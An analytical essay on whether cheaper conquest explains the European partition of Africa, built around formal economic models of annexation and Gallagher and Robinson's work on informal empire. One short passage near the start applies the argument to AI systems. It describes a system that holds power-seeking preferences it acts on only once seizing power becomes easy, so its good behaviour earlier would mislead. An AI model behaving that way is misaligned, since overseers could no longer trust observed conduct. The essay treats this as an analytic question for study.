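# Did cheaper conquest turn long-held aims into annexation? Colonial Africa and the question for AI systems

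## The claim that aims were constant and conquest became cheaper

In the partition of Africa, European powers divided nearly the whole continent among themselves between about 1880 and 1914. Africans still ruled more than 90 percent of it in 1879, according to Oliver (2005), in *The Partition of Africa on Paper, 1879–1891*. A textbook chapter, *The Scramble for Africa, 1880–1914*, puts European control in 1880 at barely 20 percent. The starting figure probably depends on how much coastal influence one counts as control. There is little dispute that by 1914 only Ethiopia and Liberia were independent. The survey *Europe and Africa* puts the area then under foreign control at more than 10.94 million of the continent's 11.5 million square miles.

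Britain, France, Germany, Portugal, Italy and Spain took part in the partition, as did King Leopold II of Belgium, who acted for himself rather than for the Belgian state. Bolt (2016) describes the outcome in *The Partitioning of Africa*. British territory ran from Egypt to South Africa, interrupted only by German East Africa. France held a block from Senegal far into Central Africa, and Portugal had large territories on both coasts. Germany took Togo, Cameroon and what are now Namibia and mainland Tanzania, and Leopold took the Congo. Italy acquired land in Somalia but failed in Ethiopia, where Emperor Menelik II's army defeated it at Adwa in 1896.

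Before this, Europeans had mostly kept to trading posts and forts on the coast. The main exceptions were French Algeria and the Cape, where the Dutch had settled in 1652 and the British began to take over in the early nineteenth century. Historians disagree about when the rush started. *The Partition of Africa* (Koponen 1993) suggests either 1876, when Leopold convened a geographical conference to launch his African venture, or 1879, when the French began to push inland from Senegal. Britain occupied Egypt in 1882. In 1884 Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, claimed his first African protectorates and called the other powers to a conference in Berlin.

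The Berlin Conference sat from 15 November 1884 to 26 February 1885, with fourteen states present and no African representatives. The *General Act of the Berlin Conference on West Africa, 26 February 1885* provided for free trade in the Congo basin and free navigation of the Congo and the Niger, and included two short articles about new claims. Article 34 required a power that took new land on the African coast, or assumed a protectorate there, to notify the other signatories. Article 35 required it to maintain enough authority in the regions it occupied on the coast to protect existing rights. The delegates did not draw the map of Africa at the conference, although many people believe they did. Separately from the Act, the powers recognised Leopold's Congo venture, which became the Congo Free State.

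In its account of the *General Act of the Berlin West Africa Conference, 26 February 1885*, the German Foreign Office's archive describes Article 35 as a duty to establish authority throughout a claimed territory, and credits it with drawing colonisation deep into the interior. But the article covers only the coasts. If a power had to govern a territory to keep it, governments had a new reason to annex that was unrelated to cheaper conquest. Under the Act's wording, that reason applied only on the coasts, though officials may have come to treat the principle as a general one.

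Most of the partition came later. Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet (2024), in *Endogenous Colonial Borders*, digitised maps of formal European claims at three dates. In 1887 the claims covered 56 percent of the land within 300 kilometres of the sea but only 22 percent of the land farther inland, or 14 percent excluding the Congo Free State. By 1895 the figures were 83 and 58 percent, and by 1902 claims covered 90 percent of the interior. A formal claim did not mean control of the land. Britain could not declare victory over the Igbo of southern Nigeria until 1910, as Bolt notes, and France needed twenty years to subdue the decentralised communities of the Ivorian forest.

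### The argument from falling costs

Europeans had traded on these coasts since the fifteenth century, so any explanation of the partition has to account for its timing. The cost-lowering explanation is the claim that aims stayed roughly constant and falling costs made annexation worthwhile. Set out as an argument, it runs as follows:

1. For decades before 1880, European governments would have liked to rule African territory, had it been cheap enough.
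2. They held back because conquering and governing it would have cost more than they stood to gain over leaving it alone.
3. In the later nineteenth century that cost fell, and fell far enough.
4. So they annexed.

Headrick (2010), in *Imperialism and Technology*, is the source usually cited for the fall in the cost of conquest. He argues that steamboats, medical advances and better firearms gave Europeans means they had previously lacked. But he calls technology a necessary explanation and does not call it sufficient. This is a weaker claim than the argument above, and many historians could accept it. Bolt more or less does. She holds that medicine and military superiority made the partition possible, and finds no single reason why Europeans wanted it. The cost-lowering explanation adds that Europeans already wanted it, so the fall in cost was decisive.

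Suppose ruling a territory would be worth 100 a year to a government, and trading with it peacefully is worth 60. The government gains by annexing only if ruling costs less than 40 a year, including the expense of conquest spread over time. That 40 is the threshold, the cost at which an actor is indifferent between taking power and its best alternative. If the cost is 50, the government doesn't annex. If the cost falls to 30, it does, as the explanation predicts. But it would also annex at a cost of 50 if a rival's tariffs cut the value of peaceful trade to 40, or if reports of gold raised the value of ruling to 120, because either change would raise the threshold to 60. An observer who sees only the annexation cannot tell whether the cost fell or the threshold rose.

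The same question arises about AI systems. A system could prefer outcomes that it does not pursue while taking power is difficult, so its good behaviour during that time would be poor evidence of what it would do once taking power became easy. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly compares what a system would expect from seizing power with its "best benign alternative".

### Latent motives

The argument starts from a latent motive, meaning a standing preference that leads to no action at present costs but would at lower ones. Here the preference is for ruling African territory, and the action is annexation. But one can posit such a motive in any case. If the only evidence that Britain wanted northern Nigeria in 1850 is that it conquered the territory around 1900, then the conquest is the evidence for the motive, the motive explains the conquest, and no fact could count against either.

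Koponen finds something close to this in the historical literature. One school, which he calls "peripheral", looks for the causes of the conquest in events inside Africa. Its members treat the urge to expand as built into any great power and ask only why it led to a particular place at a particular time. Koponen objects that this doesn't explain why European powers suddenly became interested in an interior they had almost totally neglected.

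So the definition needs a test. If people wanted a territory enough to conquer it when conquest was cheap, they should have done lesser things while it was still expensive, such as petitioning for annexation, looking for cheap substitutes, and annexing small places where that was easy. "No action" in the definition therefore has to mean no action on the scale of the eventual conquest. If a preference left no trace before the cost fell, historians have merely inferred it from the result. Written statements of the aim would also help, but requiring them would be too strict. The historians Ronald Robinson and John Gallagher, whose work on British official records Koponen draws on, found that ministers and their advisers left much unwritten because their colleagues already understood it.

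The early evidence is mixed. Paine and colleagues report that trading companies, missionaries and colonial agents often asked their home governments for resources to expand inland, and that officials kept refusing because they did not want the costs of managing larger territories of uncertain value. The petitioners wanted to expand, but the officials who refused them may not have. Their refusals fit equally well with wanting the land but thinking it too expensive, or with not much wanting it and finding cost the easiest reason to give.

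There were also small annexations in the first half of the century, when colonial administrations appeared on the coasts of Sierra Leone, the Gold Coast and Algeria. But the Netherlands and Denmark abandoned their Gold Coast posts during the nineteenth century, as Oliver points out, and one would not expect a state waiting for its chance to annex territory to do that. He also notes that neither Germany nor Italy existed as a unified state for the first sixty-five years of the century, so no German or Italian government could have held a constant aim over that period. At most, traders, explorers and writers wanted colonies before there was a state to act on that wish. In that case, the creation of the state was itself a change, which the explanation that conquest became cheaper leaves out.

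### Two costs and two kinds of control

The officials who turned down those petitions were worried about the cost of administering territory, which is separate from the cost of conquering it. The cost of conquest is the money, lives and risk needed to defeat or intimidate a territory's rulers. The cost of administration is the continuing expense of governing, policing and defending a territory, less the revenue raised there. Machine guns greatly lower the cost of conquest and may make policing cheaper, but a government still has to collect taxes and pay clerks. Bolt therefore treats the growth of administrative capacity in Europe, which sped up after the French Revolution, as a separate factor alongside weapons and medicine.

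The low cost of claiming German East Africa was a poor guide to the cost of holding it. The German claim rested on treaties that the colonial promoter Carl Peters signed with African chiefs, and Germany declared its protectorate in 1885 without first fighting a war for the territory. A private company was supposed to govern it, but uprisings against the company forced the German government to send reinforcements and take direct control in 1889. A further revolt, the Maji Maji, broke out in 1905.

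Bismarck had hoped to avoid "colonies in the French sense", with a bureaucracy to administer them and an army to police them, and he turned to chartered companies, private firms to which a state granted the right to rule. Britain used them too, on the Niger and in eastern and southern Africa. Such companies count as cheap substitutes under the test for a latent motive, but they are weaker evidence because the best-known ones date from the 1880s, when the rush was already under way. They show that governments were trying to save on administration, and tell us much less about what those governments had wanted in 1850.

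The other distinction is between two things a government can get for its money, formal rule and informal control. Formal rule is control of a territory through annexation or constitutional subordination, with responsibility for governing it. Informal control is influence over a territory through trade, treaties, finance or the threat of force, without sovereignty over it. Britain had long relied on informal control in most of the accessible parts of Africa. Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, recalled in 1890 that it had done so "without being put to the inconvenience of protectorates or anything of that sort". Gallagher and Robinson summarized the policy as "informally if possible and formally if necessary".

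Where a power already had informal control, this was usually its best peaceful alternative, meaning the most valuable option open to an actor that does not seize power. Annexation could therefore happen because formal rule became cheaper or because informal control stopped working, and people who write about the partition often fail to separate the two. Koponen leans towards the second explanation. France and Portugal tried to extend their high tariffs to parts of Africa, British and German traders faced exclusion, and governments that would have settled for open markets claimed land to keep it open. Britain and Germany could have responded this way even if conquest had not become cheaper for them. But an earlier fall in the cost of conquest may still have been necessary. If French officers marched inland because they could now win, then cheaper conquest for France helped undermine Britain's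 informal control.

### What has to be true

For the cost-lowering explanation to succeed, four things must hold, and different evidence bears on each.

1. Aims were stable. The relevant evidence is what officials wrote before the costs fell, and what they did with the cheap opportunities they had. Headrick raises a difficulty here, since he holds that a technological advantage "is itself a motive for imperialism". If better guns created a wish to use them, the fall in cost changed the aims as well, and one can no longer treat the aims as a fixed background.

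2. Costs fell. Campaign budgets, death rates among European troops and colonial accounts bear on this, and one has to read them separately for conquest and for administration. What officials expected to pay counts for more than what they eventually paid. Koponen argues that they decided in "radical uncertainty", on the strength of an Africa they had mostly imagined, so a real fall in cost that nobody in the ministry had noticed explains nothing about the ministry's decision.

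3. Costs fell before the annexations. This calls for dates, place by place. Bolt has Europeans using quinine against malaria from the 1840s, which is the right order but leaves some forty years to account for. Paper claims add a complication. A treaty and a line on a map were cheap at any time, so a claim that a power made in 1885 and enforced in 1905 has two dates, and cheaper conquest could have influenced the earlier one only through what officials expected.

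4. The rewards did not change enough to explain the result alone. Trade statistics, commodity prices, tariffs and strategic interests are the evidence here, and once more expectations count. The Suez Canal, completed in 1869, gave Britain a reason to hold Egypt that it had not had before. In the Congo, Paine and colleagues note, exaggerated reports of untapped wealth circulated in Europe in the 1870s and 1880s and helped to set off the competition for the mouth of the river.

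All four may hold for one set of people and fail for another. Bolt describes soldiers at isolated outposts, without clear orders or regular contact with home and much better armed than their neighbours, who started conquering land on their own initiative. It is quite plausible that such soldiers' ambition was constant and that cheaper conquest made the difference. The ministers who had been refusing petitions are a harder case. Koponen separates the "scramble", in which private and local agents raced for territory, from the "partition", which their governments negotiated when the race threatened to get out of control. Cheaper conquest might explain why the soldiers marched without explaining why the ministers, who could have recalled them, chose to keep the land they had taken.

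## Formal models of when annexation pays

Economists have built models of empire that help check whether falling costs of conquest would lead to annexation, and what else would. The models cannot show what happened in Africa, but they help identify the facts a historian would need to tell these causes apart.

In a simple economic model of Roman expansion, Rome can try to annex a neighbouring country in three ways. It can pay the rulers to accept annexation, send an army so strong that they give in without fighting, or send a smaller army and risk defeat. It chooses the option with the highest expected value, or does nothing if none has a positive expected value. The model's worked cases come from the Roman, Mongol, Ottoman and Nazi German empires, so applying it to nineteenth-century Africa extends it beyond them.

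### The conqueror's calculation

Let ω (omega) be the value of the territory to its present rulers, measured as the income they expect from it over the years, discounted to today. The conqueror would get kω from it before costs, so if k is 1 the territory is worth the same to both. θ (theta) measures how effective each unit of money spent on attack is against money spent on defence. At θ = 2, one unit spent on attack balances two spent on defence. The fixed cost of sending an expedition of any size is f.

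The conqueror moves first and sends an army costing g. The defenders see it coming and decide how much to spend on resistance, h. The conqueror's chance of success is then

Q = θg / (θg + h).

The defenders keep the territory with probability 1 − Q, so they choose h to maximize (1 − Q)ω − h. Their best reply is h = √(θgω) − θg, which falls to zero when g reaches ω/θ. From then on they yield, because any spending on defence would exceed the value of the extra chance of keeping the territory.

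The conqueror can work all this out in advance. Putting the defenders' reply into the formula for Q gives Q = √(θg/ω), and the conqueror picks the g that maximises kω times that probability, less g. The answer is g = θk²ω/4, which gives a chance of success of θk/2. That holds as long as θk is below 2. If θk is 2 or more, the conqueror sends ω/θ, just enough to make the defenders yield. So the expected gain is

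- θk²ω/4 − f, when θk is below 2;
- (θk − 1)ω/θ − f, when θk is 2 or more.

Without the fixed cost f, the gain from attacking would always be positive, even for an army with almost no chance of winning, because the conqueror could send a very small force. Rome would then have tried to take every country within reach, which it did not. With f in the formula, some places are not worth attacking. In the model, Rome left Scotland alone because the country was poor, hard to settle and of little strategic use.

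Suppose a territory has ω = 100 and k = 1, and an expedition has a fixed cost of 40. If θ = 1, the conqueror's best army costs 25, the defenders also spend 25, and the chance of success is 50 percent. The expected gain is 50 − 25 − 40 = −15, so the conqueror does not attack. If the fixed cost falls to 15, perhaps because steamships make an expedition easier to supply, the expected gain rises to 10 and the conqueror attacks, although the chance of success is still 50 percent. If instead the fixed cost stays at 40 and θ rises to 4, perhaps because of better rifles, the defenders yield and the gain is 100 − 25 − 40 = 35.

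The conqueror's aim is constant, since ω and k stay the same throughout and the conqueror maximises the same thing by the same rule. The central inference of the cost-lowering explanation is therefore sound. If the aim is constant and the cost of conquest falls far enough, the conqueror will annex, provided there is no better alternative. With a fixed cost of 40, the threshold for annexation is θ = 1.6.

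| Effectiveness (θ) | Money spent on the army | Chance of success | Gain after a fixed cost of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 50% | −15 |
| 1.6 | 40 | 80% | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 100% | +10 |
| 4 | 25 | 100% | +35 |

The spending column shows that the conqueror spends more on the army as it improves from θ = 1 to θ = 2, because each extra soldier now achieves more. Spending falls only after the defenders have stopped resisting. Actual campaign spending could therefore rise while conquest was getting easier, and a historian who looked only at spending, without considering the odds of winning, would conclude that conquest was getting harder.

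In the model, an attack can also be rational and still fail. A conqueror with θ = 1 and a fixed cost of 15 is right to attack, even though it will lose half the time. Italy's defeat at Adwa is therefore weak evidence that the Italians had misjudged the cost of conquest, and even weaker evidence that the cost hadn't fallen.

### Other changes with the same result

In the earlier case where the conqueror does not attack, θ = 1 and the fixed cost is 40. If the territory becomes richer, with ω rising from 100 to 220, and the weapons stay the same, the expected gain rises from −15 to +15 and the conqueror attacks.

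A more valuable prize (a higher ω) makes both sides spend proportionally more, 55 each in this case, but leaves the odds at 50 percent, while a better army (a higher θ) changes the odds. If European armies were winning far more easily in 1895 than in 1850, as in the usual accounts of the military gap, then θ had risen, and a more valuable prize alone could not explain the easier victories. The prize may also have become more valuable, though, and either change may have been large enough by itself to make annexation pay.

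A rise in k works differently. If the territory is worth more to the newcomer than to its rulers, both can gain from a deal. The conqueror can pay the rulers ω and keep (k − 1)ω. With k = 1.2 and the other numbers unchanged, buying yields 20 and attacking yields −4, so the conqueror buys. Rome did something like this with its client kings, who received citizenship, subsidies and sometimes other people's land in return for obedience. The treaties that European agents collected in Africa look similar on paper, but the model leaves out whether either side will keep its word and assumes that the rulers understood what they were selling. The chiefs who signed treaties with Carl Peters probably did not believe that they were handing their country to Germany.

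Money is another limit. With θ = 4, the conqueror in the example needs an army costing 25 to make the defenders yield. If it can cover the fixed cost but raise only 9 for the army, it has to fight, with a 60 percent chance of success and an expected gain of 11. If it can raise only 4, the expected gain from fighting is −4, so it does nothing, even though its soldiers are much better. A government in that position might start annexing territory just because it had learned to tax or borrow. This is the model's explanation of early Roman history. Until the early third century BCE, Rome fought bloody wars against its Latin and Etruscan neighbours with part-time conscripts. Later it had a standing army that the state fed and equipped, and many Italian and Greek states gave in without a fight.

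That reading is plausible but should be treated cautiously, because the values of θ and k mostly come from the outcomes they are supposed to explain. Rome's θ is judged to have been high because it won its early wars, and Rome is judged to have been short of money because it had to fight them. The Mongols, whose army of about 110,000 overcame half a million Chinese soldiers between 1211 and 1215, should have been able to rely on intimidation. They mostly attacked, so they too are judged to have been short of resources. There is some independent support for this, since the Mongols numbered only about a million and nomads are hard to tax, but there is very little in other cases. With four or five adjustable quantities, one can fit almost any annexation, or failure to annex, without questioning whether the conqueror wanted territory. Explanations based on latent motives have the same weakness.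 Testing the model on Africa would require measuring the weapons, the prize and the money separately, before looking at who annexed what.

### Adding administration and informal control

The Roman model leaves out the cost of administration. It also leaves out any peaceful option short of sovereignty, since even client kings count as annexed. Both are essential for Africa and easy to add. The extension below is not part of the original model and uses invented numbers to show how the comparison works.

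With ω = 100 and k = 1 as before, θ = 4 and a fixed cost of 40, conquest yields 35. Suppose that governing the territory costs 10, again as a single sum in today's money, and that informal control is worth 30. Formal rule then nets 25, less than informal control, so the government trades and leaves the rulers in place even though conquest would succeed without a battle.

| Case | θ | Cost of administration | Informal control | Formal rule | Choice |
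|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak army | 1 | 10 | 30 | about −20 | Informal control |
| Strong army | 4 | 10 | 30 | 25 | Informal control |
| Strong army, free administration | 4 | 0 | 30 | 35 | Formal rule |
| Strong army, failing informal control | 4 | 10 | 10 | 25 | Formal rule |
| Weak army, failing informal control | 1 | 10 | 10 | about −20 | Informal control |

In this example, a strong army is not enough to make the government annex, but either of two further changes can be. If administration becomes free, formal rule is worth 35 and informal control 30, so the government annexes. If administration still costs 10 but the value of informal control falls from 30 to 10, formal rule is worth 25 and the government also annexes. The annexation looks the same whether formal rule became cheaper or the best peaceful alternative got worse.

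The government's papers might help to distinguish the two explanations. If administration had become cheaper, officials would probably write about hut taxes, railways and chartered companies that would cover their own costs. If informal control was failing, they would probably complain about tariffs, unpaid debts and rulers who could no longer keep the roads open, and they might well annex while grumbling about the expense. Such reluctance would be hard to reconcile with a long-held wish for territory that had become affordable.

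In the weak-army rows, the government doesn't annex even when informal control fails, because an expected loss of about 20 is worse than a poor trade worth 10. So the better army was necessary even in the case where failing informal control set off the annexation. If one historian said that rifles caused that annexation and another said that tariffs did, both would be naming a necessary condition. The useful questions for them to argue about are which of the two changed last, and which changed at the same time as annexation in one place after another.

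### Conquest when soldiers could be working

A different economic model covers both the growth and the end of empire, and it lets the desire for territory vary. The imperial country divides its people's time between working at home and fighting abroad. Its income is what the remaining workers produce at home, plus a share of the colony's wealth, minus a fixed cost, W, of having colonies. The share depends on how well and how hard each side fights. If the country stays out, everyone works at home and it doesn't pay W.

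Here better weapons are necessary for conquest without being sufficient. Below a certain level of military technology it isn't worth sending anybody. Above that level, the captured wealth still has to cover both W and the output lost at home. Suppose a country produces 100 when everyone works and 95 when some are away fighting, captures wealth of 12 and pays a fixed cost of 5. It ends up with 102, so colonising pays. If its productivity then triples while the army and the prize stay the same, it can have 300 by staying at home or 292 by colonising. Nothing has happened to the guns. The soldiers have simply become more valuable as workers. (In the full model both sides adjust how much they fight, and growth at home can then push the decision either way.)

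This complicates the claim that conquest became cheaper. European workers became more productive throughout the nineteenth century, so by this reasoning the output lost by sending each European soldier to Africa also rose. Conquest became cheaper overall only if improvements in weapons, medicine and transport more than offset that rise. They may well have done so, especially if the soldiers were few or recruited in Africa, but this needs evidence.

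The fixed cost W also differs from the f of the Roman model, which a conqueror pays again for every expedition. W is a single cost of being a colonial power, however many territories the power holds. Suppose four territories would each yield 9 before the fixed cost, and W is 40. Together they yield 36, so the country takes none of them. If conditions improve slightly and each yields 11, the total is 44 and the country takes all four. A gradual fall in costs can therefore produce a sudden rush. This helps the cost-lowering explanation with one of its harder problems: why the rush inland came so suddenly when quinine and steamboats had been around for decades. But a gradual rise in the value of colonies would produce the same rush. The mechanism also works in reverse. Once a power has given up some colonies, the rest must cover the whole fixed cost, which may be one reason empires collapsed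 so quickly after 1945.

An army that can win battles may still be bad at occupying a country. In the Roman model the contest ends when the defenders lose or yield, but in this one the people of the colony keep dividing their time between work and insurgency, and the imperial power has to keep fighting to hold its share. Nationalism makes this harder for the occupier because insurgents fight with more determination. It also makes everybody else less willing to cooperate, as Gandhi's campaign of civil disobedience showed in India, and machine guns are of limited use against people who won't work or pay taxes.

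In the model, this growing resistance is only a secondary cause of the end of empire. Nationalism had spread around the world by the 1930s, but the great empires lasted for another generation. In some later occupations, such as those of Chechnya and Iraq, the occupier stayed despite fierce opposition because it thought the cause justified the losses. On this account, the more important change was that rich countries stopped wanting territory for what they could extract from it. The great powers of 1960 had far better weapons than those of 1890, yet they were giving colonies away. Easier victory in battle is plainly not sufficient for annexation, although harder occupation may explain part of the retreat.

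Under the cost-lowering explanation, governments had a constant aim, which could be either wealth and security or rule over African territory. In the model, the country always wants income, but it wants territory only while territory brings in more income than the alternatives do. If "aims were constant" means only that governments always wanted to be richer and safer, it is probably true but explains almost nothing, because it is equally true of governments that abandoned their colonies. The claim has content only if it means that governments wanted to rule African territory, just as strongly, throughout the decades when they did not do so. That would be false of ministers who wanted trade and security in 1850 and concluded in 1885 that annexation had become the way to get them.

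### Empire as costly governance

In the Roman model, annexation can create wealth as well as transfer it, since k may be above 1, but the model takes the size of k as given. *Rise and Fall of Empires in the Industrial Era* (Bonfatti and Coşar, 2024) shows how such a gain could arise from trade. An empire's common laws, language and currency reduce the cost of trade between an industrial country and its agricultural colonies. The industrial country takes the gain in taxes, but a colony taxed too heavily will rebel, and a successful rebellion costs the colony only a fraction μ (mu) of its income. The highest safe tax leaves the colony as well off inside the empire as it would be after a revolt.

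Each extra territory costs more than the last to govern and police, and the industrial country keeps adding territories until that cost equals the tax it can collect. In Bonfatti and Coşar's simulation, the tax is about 3.6 percent of a colony's income when only one country has industrialised. The first territory costs about 1.4 percent to run, and the cost reaches 3.6 percent after fifty of the world's two hundred territories. When seven countries have industrialised, colonies can buy manufactures from several of them, so cheap access to any one is worth less. The tax falls to 2 percent and each empire holds only about thirteen territories, though together the seven hold about ninety, far more than the single empire's fifty. Bonfatti and Coşar chose the cost figures to give the first empire a quarter of the world, roughly Britain's share of world population at its peak, so the sizes are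 not findings. The model matters here for its mechanism, in which empires come and go because the gains from trade change while the schedule of governing costs stays fixed.

So the model illustrates the rival explanation, in which rewards drove annexation. In Africa, it fits the newcomers fairly well. Germany, Belgium and Italy were industrialising and acquired colonies soon afterwards, though Leopold acted for himself rather than for Belgium. It fits Britain and France less well, because in the simulation every empire shrinks steadily from the moment it forms, as Bonfatti and Coşar acknowledge, while the British and French empires grew for most of the century. It fits Portugal worst, because Portugal took a large part of Africa with very little industry.

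Their historical evidence does not separate rewards from costs either. Across the thirteen empires that existed between 1830 and 1913, the more industrialised ones tended to expand more, with a correlation of 0.59, but industrial countries had modern rifles and steamships as well as goods to sell. In the model, a country can form an empire only once it has industrialised, so it gains the ability to govern colonies and a reason to want them at the same time. If military strength makes it harder for colonies to rebel, μ rises and the imperial power can tax them more. With seven industrial countries, raising μ from about 0.9 to 1.4 percent roughly doubles the size of each empire. Better weapons therefore count as a larger reward here, whereas the Roman model would have counted them as a lower cost, so the distinction depends partly on how the model is set up.

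Bonfatti and Coşar consider informal control but deliberately leave it out. If an industrial country could improve a territory's institutions from outside, at lower cost, and the local rulers paid for the benefit, both sides would be better off than under formal rule. They doubt that this was possible everywhere. Some territories had no state through which to carry out reforms. In others, the rulers could not bind themselves to carry out the reforms or to keep paying afterward. These are reasonable grounds for thinking that informal control might be worth very little. But where Britain had already relied on it for decades, one can't simply assume that it was unavailable, and has to ask when it was worth 30, when it was worth 10, and what happened in between.

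### Who decides, what they know and who else is there

All of these models assume a single decision-maker for each imperial power, who pays the costs and enjoys the gains. In the partition of Africa there were often two, an officer on the spot and a minister at home. Suppose θ = 1 and the fixed cost is 40, so that the minister expects a loss of 15 from an expedition and refuses to send one. For an officer whose garrison is already in place, the 40 has been spent, and an attack has an expected gain of 25. If he attacks without orders and wins, the minister can't recover the money spent on the conquest. Keeping the territory is worth 90 (100 less 10 for administration), and giving it back for informal control is worth 30 at most, so the minister keeps it. A minister who would never have ordered the conquest can therefore be consistent in keeping the territory, with no change in his aims or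 in any of the costs. His choice at that stage depends on the cost of administration, and if that were 80 he ought to hand the territory back.

The models also assume that the conqueror knows its own strength. Suppose it believes θ is 4 when it is really 1. It sends an army costing 25 and expects the defenders to yield. The defenders know θ is 1, so they spend 25 on resistance and have an even chance of winning. The conqueror expected a gain of 35 but faced an average loss of 15. Koponen holds that officials were deciding about an Africa they had largely imagined. If so, a change in the reports reaching London or Berlin could start an annexation as easily as a change in rifles.

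The models also mostly leave out rivals. In the Roman model, rivals can enter only through θ. The model uses θ to explain Austria's surrender to Germany in 1938, when Britain and France would not help and Austria's defences therefore counted for little. Bonfatti and Coşar assume a world large enough that empires never get in each other's way, though they accept that fear of losing future markets may have driven real empires to expand. Competition plays a larger part in an earlier trade model, from Bonfatti's *Trade and the Pattern of European Imperialism, 1492-2000*. There, the value of being able to restrict a colony's trade depends on how much trade there is and how much other countries compete for it.

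Adding a rival to the example can lead a government to annex a territory even though no cost has fallen and it wants the territory no more than before. Suppose informal control is worth 30 to the government if its rival stays out, and 10 if the rival annexes the territory and raises tariffs. Formal rule is worth 25 to whoever moves first. If the government thinks the rival will move with probability p, waiting is worth 30 − 20p on average, so annexing at once is better when p is above 25 percent. Two governments that would both rather leave the territory unannexed may therefore race to annex it because each suspects the other. An agreement that both trusted would stop the race.

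## What official records show about European aims

In the models, the conqueror's aim is an assumption. Historians have gone to the archives to find out whether European governments had a constant aim. The best-known argument that Britain did is John Gallagher and Ronald Robinson's *The Imperialism of Free Trade* (1953), which disputes an account that both admirers and critics of the empire accepted. In that account, British governments of the mid-nineteenth century believed in free trade and thought colonies a burden, but around 1880 they lost faith in free trade and began to annex territory. If this were true, the cost-lowering explanation would fail at its first step for Britain, because the aim would have changed just before the annexations.

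### Annexations in a supposedly anti-imperial period

Gallagher and Robinson begin by noting that between 1841 and 1851, when British governments were supposedly indifferent to empire, Britain occupied or annexed New Zealand, the Gold Coast, Natal, the Punjab, Sind, Hong Kong and Labuan, an island off Borneo. In the next twenty years it added Lagos, Basutoland, Oudh and Lower Burma, among other places, and founded colonies in Queensland and British Columbia.

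In 1865 a committee on West Africa recommended giving up all but one of the British settlements there. Historians had often quoted this recommendation as proof of anti-imperial feeling, but the settlements were growing while the committee sat. Gallagher and Robinson also imply that Britain abandoned no colonies in these years. Britain's withdrawal from the Orange River Sovereignty in southern Africa in the 1850s is an exception, but they treat it as a change of method.

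Britain's main interest in southern Africa was the sea route to India, which it protected by keeping other powers from acquiring bases nearby. It could do that without governing the two inland republics of the Boers, the descendants of Dutch settlers. It had annexed Natal in 1843, and in the 1860s it kept the Boers from reaching the sea at Delagoa Bay and St Lucia Bay, so the republics had to trade through British ports. It also stopped the republics from uniting in 1860. Where these measures were not enough, Britain annexed more land, including Griqualand West in 1871 under a Liberal government that one historian called the climax of anti-imperialism.

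These annexations look like what a latent motive would produce while conquest was still expensive. But they are better evidence of a wish for control in general than of a wish to rule Africa. Of the seven places on the list for the 1840s, only the Gold Coast and Natal are African, and both are on the coast. Some of the annexations were also expensive. Britain fought two wars against the Sikh state in the 1840s before it took the Punjab. A government willing to fight two wars for territory it valued may have stayed out of the African interior because it did not value the interior very highly.

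### What the slogan means

The usual summary of mid-Victorian British policy was "trade not rule". Gallagher and Robinson proposed replacing it with "trade with informal control if possible; trade with rule when necessary".

The constant aim in this formula is paramountcy, meaning that Britain has the leading influence in a region and can keep its trade and strategic routes there secure. Governments preferred to achieve this by informal means and turned to formal rule only when those means had failed to provide that security.

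Whether informal control was possible depended on the place. Gallagher and Robinson list how valuable the territory was, how strong its political institutions were, whether its rulers would cooperate, and whether its society could survive economic change without outside control. It also depended on how free domestic politics and rival powers left Britain to act. So the same government could rule India and rely on influence in Latin America in the same year without being anti-imperialist in Latin America.

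Gallagher and Robinson describe officials who disliked formal rule even where they could have imposed it, because it brought expense and responsibility that informal control avoided. So "necessary" in the slogan doesn't mean "affordable". If officials had been waiting for conquest to become cheap, the slogan would have been something like "informally while conquest is expensive, formally once it is cheap".

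They also give figures to show how little British business depended on the formal empire. Between 1815 and 1880 Britain accumulated an estimated £1,187 million of credit abroad, no more than a sixth of it in the formal empire. In no year of the century did the empire buy much more than a third of British exports. In their view, Britain had secured the most valuable regions long before the partition, and tropical Africa was almost the last and least valuable of what remained. It would then be surprising if governments had wanted to annex it for decades.

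### Formal rule as a last resort

The record of the 1880s suggests that British governments had not wanted African territory all along. Until 1887, according to Gallagher and Robinson, party leaders were hardly keener on extending British rule than their mid-Victorian predecessors had been, and even after that they were keen only occasionally. When supporters of the missions in Nyasaland, now Malawi, pressed the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, for help in 1888, he told them that it was not the government's duty and that "we should be risking tremendous sacrifices for a very doubtful gain."

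Britain also tried to let others govern while its merchants went on trading. It offered to recognise foreign claims in return for free trade and access in agreements with Portugal in 1884, which it never ratified, over the Congo in 1885, and with Germany over East Africa in 1886. A Foreign Office paper of 1884 proposed the same approach for the west coast, where Britain would secure as much freedom of trade as it could while "yielding to others the territorial responsibilities". It would seek compensation on the east coast, which mattered more to the defence of India.

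The Foreign Office's willingness to let other powers have the land is hard to reconcile with a long-held wish for territory, since steamships, quinine and modern rifles were all available by 1884 and a claim required little more than a treaty and a flag. But the reason given in the paper was that Britain was vulnerable in Egypt, which it had occupied two years earlier, and that competing with other powers in West Africa seemed unwise. A government could reach that judgement while still wanting the territory.

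Gallagher and Robinson give two reasons why Britain annexed so much anyway. Foreign powers were challenging its position in tropical Africa, and the region had relatively few large, strong states through which Britain could work informally. The shortage of such states could get worse over time, because European trade and loans strained local governments, sometimes until they collapsed. Gallagher and Robinson's main example is Egypt.

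Doubts about informal control had begun earlier. According to an account of the partition on the Victorian Web, informal control had produced disappointing results among non-European peoples by the 1860s and 1870s, and the Chinese and Ottoman empires were unwilling to reform along liberal lines. But disappointment alone did not lead to annexation. According to Gallagher and Robinson, Britain won two wars in China, gained few new customers, and then helped to prop up the government in Peking. Britain still had a government to deal with there, and no rival had yet shut it out. In much of Africa, Britain had no government to deal with, a rival had shut it out, or both.

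Gallagher and Robinson agree with the cost-lowering explanation that aims were constant, but they argue that Britain turned to annexation because the alternative got worse. In the earlier numerical example, this is the case where the value of informal control falls from 30 to 10 and the cost of ruling stays the same. The slogan therefore doesn't support the claim that conquest became cheaper. It could be true even if European weapons had not improved after 1850, as long as Britain was already strong enough to defeat the states it annexed.

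Gallagher and Robinson describe a constant aim of secure trade and strategic routes, which also differs from the latent wish to rule that the cost-lowering explanation needs. Governments actively pursued this aim throughout the century by cheaper means than rule, which they saw as one of the costs of achieving it.

Their theory does take the cost of conquest into account. They write that Britain used its power when local states failed to provide satisfactory conditions and "when their relative weakness allows". Cheaper conquest would have made more states weak enough to meet the second condition. They also remark that British leaders did not feel confident enough to complete the reconquest of the Sudan until 1898, although they thought the region vital. In that case, at least, British leaders seem to have wanted the region for years before they felt able to take it.

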